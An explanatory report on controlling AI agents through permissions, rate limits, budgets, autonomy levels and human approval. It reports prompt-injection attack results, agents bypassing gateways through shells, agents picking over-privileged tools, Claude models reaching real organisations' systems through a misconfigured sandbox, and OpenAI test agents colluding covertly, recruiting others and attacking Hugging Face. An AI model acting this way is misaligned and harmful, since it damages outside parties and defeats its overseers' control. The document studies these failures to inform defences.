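Progent helps newer models less in absolute terms because they already resist more attacks without it. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, it cut attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. For example, a planted recommendation can still influence an agent that is allowed to buy one product from a list, and an attack can cause an agent to put false statements in a summary.

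### What a strict allowlist costs

Kodathala's aiAuthZ runs on a separate computer from the agent, so an attacker who controls the agent can't edit aiAuthZ's rules. It also requires a cryptographic signature on each user's message, so a stranger in a shared chat who claims to be the agent's owner gets no extra permissions without the owner's secret key.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, this identity check made no difference because the hidden instructions acted through the user's own agent. The protection came from an allowlist of known payees. With no defence, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash completed all the ordinary tasks, and no attack succeeded against either. With the allowlist, there were still no successful attacks, but both models completed only 80% of the ordinary tasks because the allowlist blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee.

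Kodathala accepts that the gateway did more harm than good for a model that already resisted every attack. But across both models, it stopped seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. The test was small, with 20 combinations of task and attack for each model and setting. No successes in 20 independent attempts would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. A bank might accept having some legitimate payments blocked to rule out that risk, but someone who often pays new suppliers would probably turn the allowlist off.

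### Authority passed to sub-agents

A main agent often divides its work among sub-agents, and hidden instructions can deceive any of them. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, narrows permissions at every handover. A set of permissions S lists the resources R that an agent may use, the types of action A it may take, the classes of data D it may handle and the combinations of actions X that it may not make. When an agent with permissions S₁ passes work to one whose role has permissions S₂, the sub-agent gets:

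S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent may do only what both the main agent's permissions and its own role allow, and the prohibitions of both apply to it. If the main agent may read and send email, and the sub-agent's role allows it to read and delete email, the sub-agent may only read. A chain of handovers therefore can't create a permission that the user never gave the main agent.

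The list X covers dangerous combinations of actions. The system records which types of action the agents have taken during a session and blocks any call that would complete a prohibited pair. For example, once an agent has read a confidential document, it can no longer send an external email. An attacker might try to get around this by having the agent copy the document to a file and send the file through an internal channel, so the system can also prohibit longer sequences.

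Muruaga tested the pairs on 544 data theft attempts in InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. None succeeded when the list of prohibited pairs was complete, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was left out. Combination rules also do little to prevent harm that takes only one permitted action. On 510 such cases from the same benchmark, 60.4% of the attacks still succeeded.

In another test, Muruaga inserted malicious calls directly into AgentDojo runs, as if an attacker had complete control of the model, so the results didn't depend on the model's ability to resist. Data theft succeeded 75% to 100% of the time without the system, depending on the kind of attack, and never with it. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as adding false calendar entries. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used the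 same type of action as the user's task. For example, a rule that lets an agent create calendar entries also lets it create false ones.

Under strict rules, this protection reduced the agents' success on the user's tasks by an average of 13.9 percentage points. The loss was 8.6 points when simulated human approval allowed some of the blocked actions. Banking tasks were among the worst affected, with success falling from 68.8% to 50.0% under strict rules.

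Muruaga proves that a complete list of prohibited pairs prevents every prohibited outcome that needs two types of action, but someone has to complete the list. The eight types of action in the office tasks form 28 possible pairs, of which Muruaga prohibited seven, along with eight longer sequences. The system must also check calls one at a time, so that two sub-agents can't each complete half of a prohibited pair at the same time. It keeps its record for only one session, so an agent can evade the rule by saving a document in one session and sending it in the next, much as saved notes can defeat a limit on context. Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

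### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but within those limits it can still use more power than a task requires. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave models 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Every tool could complete the task, but three had much broader powers. For instance, to change one employee's manager, an agent could use the normal personnel form or bypass the usual checks by writing directly to the employee database.

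Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool too early, before trying all the weaker ones, in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, but below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Temporary errors in the weaker tools caused much of this behaviour. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce it. One such method cut a small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's early use of stronger tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

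A simple remedy is to tell the model how powerful each tool is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the tasks with eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, early use of stronger tools fell from 38.4% to 19.1%.

But the labels mostly just delayed the use of stronger tools. The model tried each weaker tool once, met an error each time and then used a stronger one. The share of tasks it completed without any stronger tool rose only from 18.8% to 21.5%. When the researchers also told it to prefer minimal permissions and retry failed tools, the share reached 51.1%, the largest improvement among the eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool, but without labels or instructions it completed only 19.9% of the tasks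 because it usually stopped and reported the errors.

These tests probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are, since the weaker tools always worked on a second try. In real use, a failed tool may stay broken, and switching to a stronger one may then be sensible. Even so, an operator can't rely on an agent to avoid using a powerful tool, so removing the tool is safer than labelling it if the task doesn't need it.

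### Why a command shell collapses the scale

A command shell is a program that runs typed instructions on a computer. With it, an agent can read, change and delete files, install software and connect to the internet, as far as the user's account allows. If an operator gives an agent permission to read files but not delete them, then adds a shell, the agent can use the shell to delete them anyway.

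Restricting an agent's shell to certain commands helps only if those commands are narrow, like the one for listing files. If the rules allow the programming language Python, the agent can run any program it can write in Python, including one that deletes or uploads files. Checking each program before it runs can't fully solve this, because no checker can predict what every possible program will do.

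Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally requests approval before it runs a command, but users can write rules that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule as of June 2026. It also reports that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent in practice.

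Anthropic doesn't specify whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. Nearly half of all users had given the agent almost full access if the figures cover all active users, and about a quarter if they cover only those with a rule. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

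These users used a broad rule because it was the easiest way to get fewer interruptions, not because they were attacking the system. Anthropic's new default mode ignores such rules and has an automated classifier review the commands instead. This closes the gap in the rules, but it replaces a fixed check with a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

A shell can also let an agent bypass a separate gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that still had their own shell, file and web tools, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala recommends removing the overlapping tools or putting the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest option is to keep passwords and access keys on the gateway, so an agent that bypasses it has nothing to log in with.

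Web browsers raise a similar problem. An agent may control a browser through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish opening a page from buying something. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites, where the difference is visible.

### When the real permissions differ from the intended ones

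An operator who can't restrict individual commands can instead run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no valuable files and, usually, no internet connection. The agent can then have a full shell, because the sandbox limits what it can reach. This works only if the operator has set up the sandbox correctly.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed. A review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents across six runs.

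Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January 2026. The earlier search had missed a set of transcripts from machines that also had internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, examined 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case of similar or greater severity. All four incidents happened in tests by the same partner. The models ran without the safeguards that normally restrict hacking, as is standard in such tests.

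The instructions described a limit that didn't exist. Stating a limit in a prompt doesn't enforce it, and this statement may have made matters worse, since a model that believes its surroundings are simulated has less reason to be careful. A tester could have found the error by trying to reach an outside website from the sandbox before each run. An independent record of outgoing connections could also have revealed the January incident at the time instead of about seven months later.

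eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes the company as blaming both poor operational security and two problems with the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the three incidents it had reported by then with a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it also took unauthorised actions. Blocking internet access would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but an agent that needs the internet for its work requires narrower rules about which sites it may contact and what it may do there.

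## Limits on how fast agents act

A rate limit restricts how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Without one, an agent allowed to issue refunds of up to $500 could issue one a day, or one every second until someone noticed. Slower hardware also delays an agent, but a rate limit directly caps the number of actions.

### How a token bucket works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket algorithm. Its "tokens" are permits to act, not the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. The operator chooses the bucket's size, b, and its refill rate, r.

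1. The bucket starts full, with b permits.
2. The software adds permits at the rate r, but never more than the bucket can hold.
3. When the agent requests an action, the software removes one permit and lets the action through.
4. If no permit is left, the software rejects the action, and the agent can try again later.

Suppose the bucket holds ten permits and gains two a minute. After a quiet period, the agent can act ten times at once, then has to wait 30 seconds for each further action. A rule of one action every 30 seconds would allow as many actions in the long run, but opening ten files to answer a question would take the agent four and a half minutes.

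AWS's *REL05-BP02 Throttle requests*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends the algorithm for protecting services from floods of requests. A flood is a problem because of the number of requests, but the harm an agent does also depends on what each action achieves.

### A bound on losses

Suppose an agent starts doing damage when its bucket is full, and the operator stops it after a time T. The agent can use the b permits already in the bucket and the rT permits that arrive before it is stopped. If no single action can cost more than L, then:

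loss ≤ (b + rT) × L

With b = 10, r = 2 a minute, T = 30 minutes and L = $500, the agent can take at most 70 actions and lose at most $35,000. This bound holds whether the agent is faulty, deceived or malicious, and however capable it is.

If fifty agents each have their own bucket, the bound rises to $1.75 million. One shared bucket with the same settings would bring it back to $35,000, but each agent could then act only once every 25 minutes on average. An operator can choose a limit in between. For example, a shared bucket that holds 50 permits and gains ten a minute has a bound of $175,000.

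The result depends heavily on how quickly the operator reacts:

| Time until the operator stops the agents | Bound for one agent | Bound for fifty agents with separate buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| 30 minutes | $35,000 | $1.75 million |
| 1 day | $1.4 million | $72 million |
| 14 days | $20 million | $1 billion |

T has to include the time between an alert and a response, which can be long if reviewers are tired of false alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, 2026, two weeks before the company's agents began attacking Hugging Face in July. OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

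### When the bound fails

The formula is little help if one action can do unacceptable damage. An agent needs just one permit to delete the only copy of a hospital's records, and no refill rate above zero prevents that. Preventing such actions requires a restriction on the tool itself.

The bound also needs a ceiling on the loss per action, such as a $500 maximum on a refund tool. Without one, a single transfer could be any amount. Even with a ceiling on each transfer, an agent might bundle a thousand transfers into one call and use only one permit. AWS's guidance warns against limiting the rate of requests without considering their size.

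One remedy is to require more permits for larger actions. If each permit covers $500 of possible loss, a $5,000 transfer uses ten. The same formula then applies, with L as the loss per permit, and a bucket of ten permits can never allow a single transfer above $5,000. But the software has to estimate the possible loss before the action happens, which is easy for a payment but much harder for a change to a computer program.

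Slow harm can continue below any rate limit. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill. That is about $3 a minute, which might look normal for a busy system. A cap on total spending would have stopped the agents however long it took someone to notice.

Microsoft offers such a cap, a maximum number of tool calls, alongside its token bucket. If an agent may take N actions in total, its losses cannot exceed N × L, regardless of T. The drawback is that an agent doing useful work will eventually reach the cap too.

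New agents with fresh quotas also raise the bound, and a change in an agent's status can too. According to *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting*, an agent promoted to a more trusted group in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit starts again with a full bucket of permits. An untrusted agent that has just used all ten of its permits can therefore take another 40 actions immediately after promotion to the standard group.

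### What deployed limits count

Microsoft's toolkit sorts agents into four groups by trust. By default, an untrusted agent starts with 10 permits and gets five more a second, while a standard agent starts with 40 and gets 20 more a second. Over 30 minutes, that allows up to 9,010 actions for the untrusted agent and 36,040 for the standard one. At $500 per action, the maximum totals would be about $4.5 million and $18 million. These defaults may protect a server from overload, but an operator who wants to limit financial losses would have to set them far lower.

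Another part of the toolkit gives each agent its own bucket of permits and adds one bucket that all the agents share. By default, each agent's bucket supplies ten permits a second and the shared bucket supplies 100. Every request needs a permit from both, so once ten agents are working at their full rate, an eleventh can't increase the total number of requests.

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents on software projects, for example to respond to a bug report. An example in GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* limits each user to five runs per hour. By default, these limits exempt users who can change the project's code, so they mainly restrict outsiders.

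GitHub also limits how many agents and workflows a run can start, with a default of one each. If every agent could start three more, the fifth generation alone would contain 243 agents, compared with one agent under the default limit. GitHub requires a ten-second delay between agent assignments to prevent bursts.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore sends an agent's requests through a gateway, where an operator can limit requests, text tokens and open connections. These limits catch different problems. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* explains that a request lasting 50 milliseconds and one lasting 90 seconds count equally toward a request limit. An agent that reasons at length may therefore stay within that limit while using many text tokens.

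| System | What it counts | Whose activity it adds together |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's toolkit | Requests, or total tool calls | One agent's, or all agents' |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Runs, and new agents or workflows | One user's runs; new agents or workflows in one run |
| AgentCore rate limits | Requests, text tokens, open connections | One user's, a group's, or all traffic to one tool or model |
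| AgentCore temporal policies | Past actions, or a running total such as money spent | One session's |

A check on each action can miss overspending when an agent places a series of orders that are each small enough to need no approval but together exceed the budget. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (2026) describes a temporal policy that adds up spending during a session and blocks the next purchase once the budget is gone. The total covers only one session, so an operator would need another limit to catch spending spread over many sessions.

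Limits can also leave gaps depending on whose actions they add together. A user's limits still apply when an agent calls other tools under that user's identity, but not when it logs in under its own, so the operator then has to set a separate limit for the agent.

AgentCore's rate limits "fail open", so the gateway lets requests through if the limiting service is unavailable. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* therefore warns operators not to rely on them alone for security. Failing open keeps customers connected during a fault, but the loss bound does not hold until the fault ends. An operator can block a caller by setting its rate to zero, but the change can take up to 30 seconds to reach the gateway, and this delay adds to T.

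### Sharing one budget among several agents

A shared limit works only if every agent's use is added to the same total. Microsoft discovered this while testing TokenOps, a system for controlling the cost of agents. A research agent and a summarising agent were supposed to share a $2 budget, but each kept its own count, starting from zero. Together they could spend $4 and still pass every budget check.

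The developers fixed this with a single shared ledger. Before each call, the software compares the most the call could cost with the remaining budget. Reading the ledger every time adds a small delay. By default, TokenOps instead reads a local copy and updates the ledger after the call, which is faster but lets agents acting at the same time briefly overspend.

Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts apply the same principle to agents that delegate work. A contract lists an agent's task, tools, budget, time limit and conditions for success. An agent may pass part of its budget to other agents but can't create more of it. If agent j uses an amount cⱼ of a resource and the whole group has a budget B, the rule is:

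Σ cⱼ ≤ B

Ye and Tan call this a conservation law, and it applies separately to each resource, such as text tokens or web searches. For example, a main agent with 100,000 text tokens might keep 10,000 in reserve and give 30,000 to each of three helpers. If the first helper finishes after using 20,000, its unused 10,000 go back to the reserve. The main agent can then give a struggling helper up to 20,000 more without exceeding the original 100,000.

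In the largest of Ye and Tan's four experiments, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another reviewed it. With a contract, the pair was limited to 50,000 text tokens and three rounds of revision. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

| Measure | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average text tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Average rounds of revision | 3.0 | 1.7 |
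| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

The contract cut average token use by 90% and made usage far more predictable, with the standard deviation falling from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. The token budget itself probably had little effect on either, since the average run used only 7% of it. The limit on revisions and the instructions about the remaining budget are more likely causes, but the experiment didn't test them separately.

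The pair solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. This difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of quality.

The second experiment tested the conservation law on three agents that researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The main agent never allocated more than the total budget, but one helper used 56,000 text tokens from a budget of 40,000 before the software stopped it. The software can count the tokens used in a model call only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but can't stop a large one already in progress.

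An operator can limit this overshoot by capping the length of each call. Overshoot is easier to control with actions, because a gateway can count a payment, for example, before making it.

In a third experiment, on 24 urgent public announcements, contracts reduced token use by 23% with no significant change in quality. One agent without a contract got stuck evaluating its own work and never submitted anything.

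The fourth compared three settings for time and reasoning limits on 50 logic puzzles. Agents answered 70% correctly under the tightest setting and 86% under the loosest. The middle setting had a 10-second time limit, but its runs averaged 12.5 seconds, so this limit also failed to stop agents exactly on time.

These experiments mostly show that contracts prevent waste by cooperative agents. Ye and Tan did not test agents that tried to get around their budgets.

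### The Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of hacking tests that OpenAI ran on tens of thousands of agents. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research later reported that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of those joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

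The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days, but this was only about 58 per agent, or one every two hours. A limit on each agent's messages would have had to be extremely strict to reduce this traffic.

The attack itself was similar. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, and Fortune (2026) puts the number of actions at 17,600. Most of the actions failed, but together they opened a way in. The total works out to about 25 actions for each of 700 agents, if divided equally. The bucket from the earlier example would let an agent take 25 actions in seven and a half minutes.

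If all the agents had shared one such bucket for requests to Hugging Face, 17,600 actions would have taken just over six days, whereas the attack lasted about three. The right limit on attacks against an outside company was zero, and working isolation would have enforced it. A group limit is a backup for when isolation fails, so it makes sense to count all requests to the same target, whichever agent sends them.

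Limiting each agent's budget did not contain the group either. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes an agent that passed its work to another agent with the same task and a larger budget. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recruited others that had little budget left to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks. The recruits had less to lose because they were close to their limits, and the group kept what they learned after they stopped.

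OpenAI could have set a shared limit because it ran all of the agents. The limit would have had to run on a system the agents could not alter, since they gained control of some of OpenAI's internal software. It would also have had to cover agents that nobody had thought of as a group.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents under one organisation, agents that share rules across several organisations, and agents that meet on the open internet. On the open internet, nobody can impose a single budget on all the agents. A website can still limit the total requests it accepts, but a strict limit would also turn away legitimate visitors.

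### Trading halts as a precedent

Stock exchanges have long had to control many traders whose individual orders may look harmless. In the United States, trading stops on all stock exchanges for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% from the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%. The 15-minute halts don't apply near the end of the trading day.

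This kind of limit responds to the combined result of everyone's trades, so splitting a sale among a thousand accounts doesn't evade it. An operator could similarly stop a group of agents once their combined losses reached a set amount. This works only if losses become visible quickly. A share price changes within a fraction of a second, but a stolen password may do no visible damage for weeks.

A short pause can help when computers trade with one another. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, an exchange stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. US regulators found that selling pressure eased during the pause and that prices stabilised when trading resumed. The pause didn't cover individual shares, many of which continued to fall.

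The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index closed between 5% and 12% down on those days and never reached the 13% level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But nobody knows what prices would have done without the halts, and the exchanges were assessing their own rules.

Other evidence suggests that a halt can speed up the trading it is meant to slow. If traders expect the market to close, they may sell early to avoid being trapped, which pushes prices towards the limit that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described it in a theoretical model in 1994. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model in which a limit makes prices more volatile and more likely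 to reach it.

China's experience in January 2016 fits that prediction. Its new rules stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On January 4, the market reached 7% within minutes of reopening from the first halt. The same thing happened even faster on January 7, and regulators suspended the rules after four trading days. Bad economic news also drove the selling. But the gap between the two limits was small, a third of the gap between the first two American limits, and this gave traders a strong reason to sell as soon as the market reopened.

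It is unclear whether agents rush in the same way. An agent that can see its remaining budget might save its last actions for the most important work, or take risks it would otherwise avoid. Ye and Tan found that agents used fewer tokens when told how much budget remained, but the experiments did not reward rushing. In the Hugging Face incident, agents near the end of their budgets took more risks with their own tasks, but other agents had urged them to.

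AWS recommends slowing agents gradually as they approach a budget limit rather than stopping them abruptly. This removes the sudden cut-off that gives traders a reason to hurry. If an operator stops a group completely, token buckets normally refill during the pause, so fifty agents with ten permits each could take 500 actions the moment they resume. Restarting them with empty buckets would prevent that burst.

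## Levels of autonomy and human approval

A limit on an agent's autonomy level, such as making it ask a person before it deletes a file, depends on how attentive that person is, whereas a cap on the agent's actions works even when no one is watching.

### From underwater robots to AI agents

The best-known autonomy scale comes from work on underwater robots. By the 1970s, companies wanted work done at depths that were dangerous for divers, but steering a robot arm by remote control was clumsy, so engineers let computers take over parts of the job. With one system, an operator could record the steps for unscrewing a nut and then run them by pressing a button.

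*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) ranks ways of dividing work between a person and a computer on a ten-level scale. The scale runs from level 1, where the person makes all the decisions, to level 10, where the computer does. At level 5, the computer acts only if the person approves. At level 6, it acts unless the person objects in time.

The car industry uses a similar scale. According to *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), the Society of Automotive Engineers defines six levels, from 0 for no automation to 5 for a car that can drive itself in any environment. *OS-MAP* (2025) adapts these levels to agents that operate a computer, and separately scores the range of tasks an agent can handle.

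Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the original ten-level scale "mind-limiting" because it assumes that more automation must mean less human control. A camera that focuses automatically but lets the photographer choose the picture combines high automation with high human control. Shneiderman would therefore measure the two separately.

### One agent at five levels

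*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy by what is left for the user to do. Its example is an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model, tools and request are the same at every level.

| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
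|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request, completes lines of code | Plans the research and decides every step |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports | Edits the plan, analyses the data, can take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further | Comments and requests changes; can pause the agent but not take over |
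| 4. Approver | Chooses sources and data without asking | Supplies passwords and confirms the report's format |
| 5. Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Can read the activity log or press an emergency off-switch |

The levels also differ in how the agent handles an obstacle, such as an article behind a paywall. At level 2, the agent tells the user, who decides whether to skip the article. At level 4, it asks for a password and skips the article if it doesn't get one. At level 5, it keeps trying other approaches or changes its plan, and nobody can object to its solution.

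Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended. Autonomy also differs from an agent's permissions. An agent that can only use a calculator may work without supervision, while one with dozens of tools may consult its user constantly.

A developer can always add pauses for human approval to a capable agent, but removing such pauses from a weak agent doesn't enable it to finish a difficult task.

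### Certificates for a maximum level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A developer would give an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level. The outside body would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding, for example, a tool that could edit a database.

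The proposed test starts by running the agent alone. If it reaches a required score, it counts as level 5. Otherwise, a person helps a little more in each round, first by approving actions and then by giving advice, until the agent reaches the score. Its level depends on how much help it needed.

This test could give a low level to the wrong agent. An incompetent agent that never asks anyone before acting would fail alone and succeed only with a lot of help, so it might get level 1 or 2. *A certificate that is meant to limit independence should instead test whether the agent stops when it is supposed to.*

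Another gap is that the definition of a user includes other AI systems. An agent could hold a level 4 certificate and get all its approvals from a second agent, with no person involved.

One product can also span several levels of autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates Anthropic's Claude Code from level 1 to level 4 depending on its mode, and a user can switch modes with a keyboard shortcut. A certificate would have to cover the most autonomous mode available or require the developer to lock that mode.

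### Why the steps are not evenly spaced

Autonomy levels are ranked, but one step can matter far more than another. On the driving scale, a level 2 car steers and brakes while the driver watches for danger. At level 3, the car takes over that watching, and the driver may look away until it signals for help. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the step from level 4 to level 5 removes the user's power to refuse individual actions and leaves only the off-switch.

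Averaging levels therefore makes little sense. If one agent is at level 1 and another is at level 5, their average is 3, but the second can still do damage that a person would have prevented.

A step between levels can also matter less than it seems to. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a level 4 agent that needs one click of approval to do so. The two carry similar risks if the user always approves.

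*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) classifies autonomy levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. Autonomy is only one of the framework's twelve factors, and an agent whose actions are irreversible goes into the highest risk category even at level 1.

### Whether risk rises with autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tests this connection on data from real use. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls by agents its customers had built on its models. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 meant a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

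| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Moving containers of sodium and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

A cap of 5 on this autonomy scale would stop the meeting reminders but allow the agent to move the chemicals. It would also stop the theft of access keys, so the cap has some use, but an agent's task matters at least as much as its autonomy. These groups come from the extremes, so they show that autonomy and risk can diverge, but not how often.

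The scores have other weaknesses. Anthropic regards them as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements. Claude processed each call in isolation, so it could miss a series of harmless-looking steps that were dangerous in combination. It also couldn't distinguish real actions from simulated ones, and Anthropic believes many of the apparent thefts were security tests. The data come from one company's customers, and software work made up nearly half the calls.

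About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in this sample.

### Users grant more autonomy with experience

Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Some of this rise may come from users discovering the setting, since manual approval was the default at the time.

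Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change from checking each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also have given the agent harder tasks that needed more correction.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily rather than jumping whenever Anthropic released a new model. This supports Feng and colleagues' claim that autonomy can change separately from capability, although here users made the change. A developer that ships an agent at a low autonomy level therefore can't assume it will stay at that level.

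Agents also limit themselves to some extent by stopping to ask for clarification. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments, and an agent that is confidently mistaken has no reason to stop.

Based on these findings, Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions. Its later experiments test more directly whether approval works.

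### How often people stop a dangerous command

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Auto mode, the automated check that now reviews commands by default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the full results:

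| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the automated check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%), only six more than the automated check alone.

People also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on, a decline known as approval fatigue. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed the same.

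Anthropic was testing its own product, and the results support a change it wanted to make. The testers may also have been less careful than usual because the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing at stake. But even if people blocked dangerous commands four times as often in their own projects, they would still block only a little over half of them.

In practice, users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

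Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### What the automated check misses

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, which prevents the agent from using them to get an action approved. A quick filter flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged.

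The separate evaluator that decides whether Claude Code's agent has finished a task lacks this protection. It judges only what the agent has shown in the conversation. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) therefore warns against goals like "Finish the project", which the agent could satisfy just by saying the work is done.

In Anthropic's early tests, the check blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. There were only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite their history.

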